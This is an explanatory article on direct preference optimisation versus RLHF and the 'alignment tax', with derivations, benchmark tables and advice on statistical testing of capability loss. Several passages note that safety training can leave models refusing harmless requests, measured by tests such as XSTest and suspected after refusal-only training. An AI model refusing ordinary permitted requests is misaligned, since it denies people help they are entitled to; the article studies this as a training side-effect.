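# Direct preference optimisation and the trade-off between alignment and capability

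## What do alignment, capability and the trade-off between them mean here?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant. Both methods train a model to give answers that people prefer. Both can also make the model worse at things it could do before, such as arithmetic or programming, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Whether DPO reduces this loss depends partly on definitions, because researchers measure both alignment and capability in more than one way.

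### How a chat model is made

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so one can treat the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The training literature calls a model seen this way the policy.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage. It is still a poor assistant, because predicting text is a different task from helping the person who typed a question. The most likely text to follow a question may be more questions instead of an answer.

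The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its assistant version of GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, and the SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

The last stage, preference training, uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Training usually starts from the SFT model. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, is the baseline for measuring how far the policy has drifted.

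### RLHF step by step

RLHF begins by collecting preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, since two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

The next step fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

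$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards mean even odds, a gap of 1 means that the answer with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

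Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well on the reward model without straying too far. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts and $r_\phi$ is the fitted reward model. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the policy writes. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the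 two models agree exactly. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

A toy example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the reward model scores the first 1 and the second 0. A policy that gives the first answer 90% probability raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is only 0.04, and the best policy gives the first answer almost 100% probability. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty nearly cancels the gain, and the best policy gives the first answer about 73%.

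Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, so a policy that produces very different responses can get high scores for bad text. Second, the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas training on reward alone would push it towards a few high-scoring ones.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because a response is a string of discrete tokens and one cannot differentiate through the choice of tokens. Classic RLHF therefore uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, the training program subtracts the KL penalty, and PPO adjusts the parameters to make responses that did better than expected more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF,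 Lambert counts four models in this loop: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a value model that estimates the expected score. DPO pursues the same objective with one loss computed directly on the preference pairs, and needs only the policy and the reference model.

### What counts as alignment

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, but they acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader "human values". The same holds for nearly all work on DPO, where an "aligned" model is one whose answers suit the people or systems that labelled the data.

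The easiest measure to compute is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The policy generates no text during this test, so a high score does not guarantee that its own answers have improved.

Win rate comes closer to what users see. Two models answer the same prompts and a judge picks the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of equal size 85% of the time. Most recent studies use another language model as the judge. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) use four tests of this type: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and an Elo rating, which converts wins and losses into points as in chess. They note that earlier work found that such judges are sensitive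 to the length and order of the answers and favour their own output.

Harmlessness needs its own tests. A careful evaluation checks both how often the model refuses dangerous requests and whether it answers innocent requests that merely sound dangerous. Without the second check, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages scores on four safety datasets, including StrongReject, which contains harmful requests, and XSTest, which checks for needless refusals.

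### What counts as capability

Capability means performance on tasks that preference training did not set out to teach. Five benchmarks recur:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions across 57 academic subjects and stands for general knowledge.
- GSM8K consists of school-level word problems in arithmetic, with 1,319 in the test set.
- HumanEval asks for 164 short Python functions, which a program checks by running them.
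- IFEval gives instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words.
- ARC, usually in its harder "Challenge" version, asks multiple-choice questions from school science. It has nothing to do with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

These tests are old by the standards of the field. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and no longer differ measurably. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. Some questions are also faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review that judged 42% of GSM8K questions invalid. Saturation matters less for measuring an alignment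 tax than for ranking the best models, because the tax is a fall in score and a score near the ceiling has plenty of room to fall. However, easy questions can still miss damage that harder ones would reveal.

Researchers also draw the line between alignment and capability in different places. Ouyang and colleagues treat following instructions as part of alignment, while many later studies count IFEval, which tests instruction following, as a capability benchmark. This choice can change the result. If preference training adds ten points on IFEval and removes ten on GSM8K, a capability average over both shows no alignment tax.

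### The tax and the gain as numbers

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, give definitions that cover most of the literature. Let $C$ be a model's average score on a set of capability benchmarks and $A$ its score on an alignment measure, in their case preference accuracy. Then

$$F = C(\text{reference}) - C(\text{trained}), \qquad R = A(\text{trained}) - A(\text{reference})$$

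$F$ is the alignment tax, and a positive value means a loss. $R$ is the alignment gain.

Kim and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a public set of human comparisons about harmlessness. $C$ is the average over the five benchmarks above. One version of the model trained on the full dataset and another on a random 5% of it:

| Model | $C$ | $A$ | Tax $F$ | Gain $R$ |
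| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 76.86 | 45.25 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO, full data | 71.44 | 53.92 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| DPO, random 5% | 75.78 | 52.25 | 1.08 | 7.00 |

The full dataset bought 1.67 points more alignment than the random sample and cost 4.34 points more capability.

The choice of starting point also affects $F$. Meta had already put this model through SFT and preference training, so the 5.42 points were lost in a further round. Sun and colleagues define the tax from the pretrained model instead, so their figure includes the effect of SFT. Suppose a model scores 60 after pretraining, 65 after SFT and 63 after DPO. The tax is 2 points when measured from the SFT model, but minus 3 (a gain) when measured from the pretrained model. The SFT model is the right baseline for judging DPO itself.

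A positive $F$ also does not prove that the model has lost an ability. Sun and colleagues list miscalibrated refusals and benchmark sensitivity among the possible causes. A model that declines to answer, or answers in a format the scoring program cannot read, gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly. When Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting answers on GSM8K, one model's accuracy rose from 23% to 57% on the same output.

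### Why one number is not enough

The reference row in the table has the lowest tax, so a ranking by $F$ alone would put doing nothing first. A method that barely changes the model will always have a small tax, so the tax is only informative alongside the gain that came with it.

Kim and colleagues combine the two measures as $R - F$ and aim for the largest value. The random sample scores higher (5.92) than the full dataset (3.25). But this gives a point of preference accuracy the same weight as a point of benchmark score, and there is no particular reason to weight them equally. The full dataset scores higher if a point of preference accuracy counts for more than 2.6 times as much as a point of benchmark score.

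Two kinds of comparison avoid this problem. The first compares methods at equal gain, by raising $\beta$ or stopping training early so that both reach, say, $R = 7$, and then checking which has the lower $F$. The second trains each method at many settings and plots every resulting model by its tax and its gain. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, and a method is better if its frontier has a lower tax at the same gain. Kim and colleagues do this with five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. They also trained a model on a 5% sample selected to limit forgetting, which gave a tax of 0.93 and a gain of 10.82. That model beats both DPO models in the table on both measures, so it is preferable at any exchange rate between tax and gain.

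DPO's results vary widely with its settings. Mahadik and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3 family over a grid of values for $\beta$ and for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best settings scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, enough to win roughly 84% of direct comparisons. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. The learning rate that most improved scores on the capability benchmarks was five times the one that most improved chat quality. If a study runs DPO and RLHF at one setting each, a difference of a few points between them could easily come from the choice of settings rather than the methods.

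### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Many studies report that capability did not change significantly. This means that the measured gap was not too large to put down to chance. The true gap may be zero, or the test may be too weak to detect it. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is almost 4 points either way when accuracy is around 50%. On HumanEval it is about 11 points.

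In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 19 variants of DPO with the original on GSM8K, training each five times, and reports that none was significantly better. The best variant scored 4.12 points higher than the original. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were really equal, was 0.013. Because there were 19 comparisons, Li required a p-value below 0.0026, which is a sensible guard against false discoveries. But if the 4-point difference had been a loss of capability, the same rule would have classed it as not significant.

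A paired test helps to detect small differences between two models. Both models answer the same questions, so their scores are not independent. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that only the questions that exactly one model gets right carry information about the difference. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of those questions. When accuracy is near 50% and one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty in the difference by a factor of about 2.2. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could detect losses as small as 0.3%. They studied models altered to run faster, but the same arithmetic applies to a model before and after DPO.

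Even a sensitive test that finds no significant difference does not establish that no capability was lost. Establishing that requires an equivalence test. The researcher declares a margin in advance, say 2 points, and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. The researcher then tries to reject this assumption with two one-sided tests, one for a loss and one for a gain. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin. A small or noisy evaluation gives a wide interval and fails, whereas researchers using an ordinary significance test would have read the same result as "no difference".

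Singh works out how many questions this takes:

$$n \approx \frac{6.18\; p_d}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right. Among the compressed models that Singh surveyed, the median $p_d$ on GSM8K was 7.7%, which calls for 1,184 questions at a 2-point margin. A quarter of the comparisons had a $p_d$ of 19.8% or more, which calls for at least 3,068, more than the test set contains. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement. Preference training aims to change a model's answers and compression aims not to, so the numbers for DPO are probably higher. They are also minimum figures: the formula assumes that the true difference is zero, and the 80% chance of success that Singh plans for applies to the test against a loss alone. The chance of passing both tests at that size is nearer 60%.

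The choice of margin is a judgement, and it determines what the result means. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it compares differed by 30 to 48. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, uses 10. Four models there showed a detectable gap of at most 4.8 points between the languages and still counted as equivalent. With a 10-point margin and enough questions, the 5.42 points that Llama lost after DPO on the full dataset would count as no change.

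## What evidence showed that RLHF costs capability?

Evidence that alignment training can reduce a language model's capability dates back to experiments that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2021 and 2022. The two companies' results differ on which models lose capability. The term "alignment tax" predates these experiments and originally meant something broader than a fall in benchmark scores.

### Where the term comes from

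Paul Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference, used "alignment tax" for the cost, of any kind, of insisting on an aligned system. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: get developers to bear it, through persuasion or coordination, or find methods that lower it. The entry also points to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, in which the cost is delay.

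Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean how much worse a model performs on the same tests with the alignment step than without it. In a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara write that nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if aligning it doesn't reduce performance at all, and that alignment is impossible in practice if it removes all performance.

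Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. That figure doesn't measure changes in the model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues worried about lost performance because developers may not adopt an alignment technique that makes their models worse at useful tasks.

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested a prompt rather than RLHF. The 4,600-word prompt contained 14 conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and they ran seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and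 colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported that scores on several public benchmarks fell after RLHF training with PPO. Three of these benchmarks test reading comprehension: SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage does not answer, DROP requires counting and arithmetic, and QuAC presents its questions as a conversation. Scores also fell on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and on translation from French to English.

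Ouyang and colleagues then tried a remedy they called PPO-ptx. It adds ordinary pretraining to the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

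The first term is the RLHF objective from before, with the KL penalty written out. The second rewards the policy for giving high probability to text $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. At each step the training program computes one gradient from the policy's scored responses and another from pretraining text, multiplies the second by $\gamma = 27.8$, and adds the two. The added term recovered some of the lost performance, but it doubled the training time because training used eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote.

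These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples (the "few-shot" setting):

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | all |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| QuAC | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 | all |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | all |
| French to English | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |

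The contractors liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones. Recovery was less complete without worked examples (the "zero-shot" setting), where PPO-ptx regained 78% of the loss on SQuADv2 and 69% on translation, but only 15% on DROP. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the PPO model 13.08 and the PPO-ptx model 15.23.

SFT probably caused most of that DROP loss, rather than reinforcement learning. A model trained only with SFT, to imitate the contractors' demonstrations, scored 15.79, although the comparison is a little rough because PPO started from a different and shorter SFT run. On few-shot DROP, the SFT model scored slightly above GPT-3, so the loss there seems to come from PPO.

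Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler fix, raising $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 as the reference. Even at 100 times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers, so it does little to protect behaviour on other kinds of text. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

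Some of the measured loss may also reflect style. The reading-comprehension scores depend on word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when its answer is correct. Style cannot explain the fall on HellaSwag, where the model only picks among given options. Lin and colleagues later found losses from RLHF in translation, reading comprehension and general question answering, and reduced them most by merging models, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

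### Anthropic's large models gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported nearly the opposite in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They ran RLHF with PPO on seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without mixing in pretraining text, and averaged scores on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. The small models suffered what Bai and colleagues called "severe" alignment taxes. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved in the zero-shot setting and stayed level in the few-shot setting. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the one benchmark on which the large models did not gain. On HumanEval, RLHF hurt the small Python models and helped the large ones. The paper presents these results as graphs, so the exact size of the losses and gains is hard to state.

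They suggested that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. They also noted that nearly all the human feedback concerned text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was scoring the small models on text unlike its training data. Some of the small models' losses may come from this mismatch rather than from their size. The question format may also have widened the gap, since listing the answer options in the prompt tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

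In InstructGPT, by contrast, the largest model lost the most under plain PPO on all five benchmarks in the table above. Its few-shot score on SQuADv2 fell by 17.8 points, compared with 10.0 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 10.8 for the 1.3-billion one. On translation the losses were 13.4, 5.5 and 9.7, in the same order.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. Five of Anthropic's seven benchmarks are multiple-choice, while OpenAI's biggest losses came on tasks where the model writes its own answer. Prompting may explain another part. RLHF teaches a pretrained model to treat a bare question as something to answer. Few-shot prompts do the same with worked examples and no training, and the large models' gain disappeared when these were included. On programming, Bai and colleagues found that a suitable prompt helped the pretrained model slightly more than RLHF did.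 Their "alignment bonus" may therefore have come mostly from better use of abilities the model already had, in which case it could have masked a small loss.

### Safety training on reasoning models

Later work has studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually do safety training after reasoning training, so the safety training can damage reasoning ability that was expensive to develop.

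Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this on three open models with 32 billion parameters. They used SFT, so their results are evidence about safety training in general and not about RLHF or DPO. Each model trained for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every response had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. The tests were AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems), plus 1,000 harmful prompts. For the main model, s1.1-32B, the results were as follows:

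| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test but lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the score by 7.1 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On LIMO-32B, another of the three models, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without improving safety.

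These losses are large, but the training was harsh. The data contained no ordinary questions, and DirectRefusal consisted of 1,000 examples of brief thinking followed by a refusal. The model may have learned to stop reasoning early or to refuse harmless questions, and Huang and colleagues did not test for needless refusals. AIME24 also has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.00 to 30.00 is a difference of three problems.

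Reinforcement learning has produced smaller losses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 (smaller models taught to imitate it) with PPO and with GRPO, a later reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The reward was a single judgement of whether the response was safe. Capability here is an average over two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU, and safety an average over four safety benchmarks:

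| Parameters | Capability before | After PPO | After GRPO | Safety before | After PPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 44.09 | 44.21 | 30.98 | 77.95 | 79.16 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 62.10 | 61.75 | 44.03 | 83.50 | 78.65 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 72.21 | 72.49 | 65.80 | 75.85 | 82.07 |

The alignment tax, measured as the drop in average capability score, was between 0.9 and 3.8 points, while safety scores rose by 10 to 48 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reduced programming ability most, with the LiveCodeBench score falling from 39.76 to 31.33, while MMLU hardly changed. The 14-billion-parameter model's losses are too small to be conclusive, because one more or one fewer correct AIME answer changes the average by 0.67 points.

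### Is the tax only a problem of small models?

The view that the alignment tax shrinks as models get larger still rests mainly on Anthropic's early experiments. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviews how various risks change with model size and lists the tax as shrinking, but cites only Askell and colleagues and Bai and colleagues for this. Canale also notes that most such comparisons cover two to five sizes within one model family.

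Losses in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are consistent with that view, since Anthropic's crossover lay somewhere between 3 and 13 billion, but they show that the problem persists in models people use now. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found a tax of 5.35 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues released. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a smaller but statistically clear fall on MMLU after DPO, from 62.69% to 61.76%.

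The stronger objection comes from large models. InstructGPT's worst losses were at 175 billion parameters. OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF did not improve GPT-4's exam results, and lowered them unless the developers took active steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). Sun, Liu and colleagues also tested three existing safety methods for reasoning models on the distilled versions of R1, and with two of them the capability loss grew with model size. STAR-1, which uses SFT, lowered scores by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion. Alpha-Align, which uses reinforcement learning, lowered them by 2.0, 5.6 and 9.0 points at the same sizes. TARS, which also uses reinforcement learning, showed no steady trend, with a gain of 0.1 points at the smallest size and losses of 2.0 and 0.8 at the larger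 two. The researchers' own method, which adjusts each safety update so that it does not conflict with reasoning, left the three small models within 0.7 points of their starting scores or above them. When they applied it to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, MMLU still fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

The starting models have changed too. Anthropic compared its RLHF models with plain pretrained ones, which had the most to gain from learning to answer questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning models had already learned this in earlier training, so further alignment improves their benchmark scores less and any damage is easier to see. This would explain why a current 8-billion-parameter model can lose 5 points where a 13-billion-parameter model gained in 2022, although nobody in these studies tested the explanation directly.

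Larger models may still lose less capability when everything else is equal, but other choices can easily matter more. The three models that Huang and colleagues studied have the same number of parameters and the same base model, yet their losses on GPQA ranged from 1 to 23 points, depending on the safety data and on how each model had learned to reason. The 1-point loss came from training the DeepSeek model on SafeChain, whose responses were written by another DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suspect that training data similar to a model's own writing does less damage. This combination also improved safety less, reducing the share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

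## How does DPO work, and when does it match RLHF?

Most of the capability losses described so far came from RLHF or SFT. Whether to expect smaller losses from DPO depends on how closely it follows RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, and under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same model. Later work has examined what happens when those conditions fail.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

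The RLHF objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. PPO looks for the best policy by trial and error. DPO starts from a formula that gives the best policy for any reward function.

For a single prompt $x$, the objective with the KL divergence written out is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

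Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and the reward can then go inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The denominator is the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1 over all responses, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them one:

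$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, so minimising the expression means minimising the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

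Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ makes the implicit reward something a program can compute for any response:

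$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin.

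Writing the reward this way does not limit which preferences DPO can learn. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so rewards of 1, 0 and 2 are interchangeable with 11, 10 and 12. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has the implicit form, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$.

### An example with three responses

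Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 2.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Best policy | Log-ratio to reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
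| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.137$, and dividing each entry by this total gives the best policy. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference model's. The log-ratios of C and A differ by $0.857 - (-0.143) = 1$, which is the difference between their rewards. Adding $\log Z = 1.143$ to each log-ratio gives back the original rewards.

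DPO would find this policy from comparisons alone. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose C over A 73% of the time, A over B 73% and C over B 88%. Given enough labels in these proportions, the loss reaches its minimum when the margins are 1, 1 and 2. Because a policy's three probabilities must add up to 1, only the policy in the table has those margins.

The best policy depends a lot on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives C more than 99.9% of the probability. At $\beta = 10$, the probabilities are 0.504, 0.274 and 0.223, which are close to the reference model's.

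### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how DPO changes the model. If $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $g_l$ that of the rejected response's, then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,(g_w - g_l)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. One term in the last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and the other lowers that of the rejected response. The factor in front, $\sigma(\cdot)$, gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2, the weight is only 0.12, but if the rejected response's is higher by 2, the weight is 0.88.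 DPO therefore concentrates on the pairs it still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

As a plausible example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of a chosen response from −124 to −120 and lowered that of the rejected one from −129 to −131. The log-ratios are 4 and −2, so the margin is $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. The loss for this pair is 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start, and its weight is 0.35.

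The loss depends on how much more probable the policy makes the chosen response than the reference model does, not on the response's probability alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the reference model in the formula, the loss could reward the policy for preferences that the starting model already had. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and it matters later for capability.

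### What DPO removes and what it keeps

| Component | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes |
| $\beta$ | Yes | Yes |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Value network | Yes | No |
| Sampling responses during training | Yes | No |

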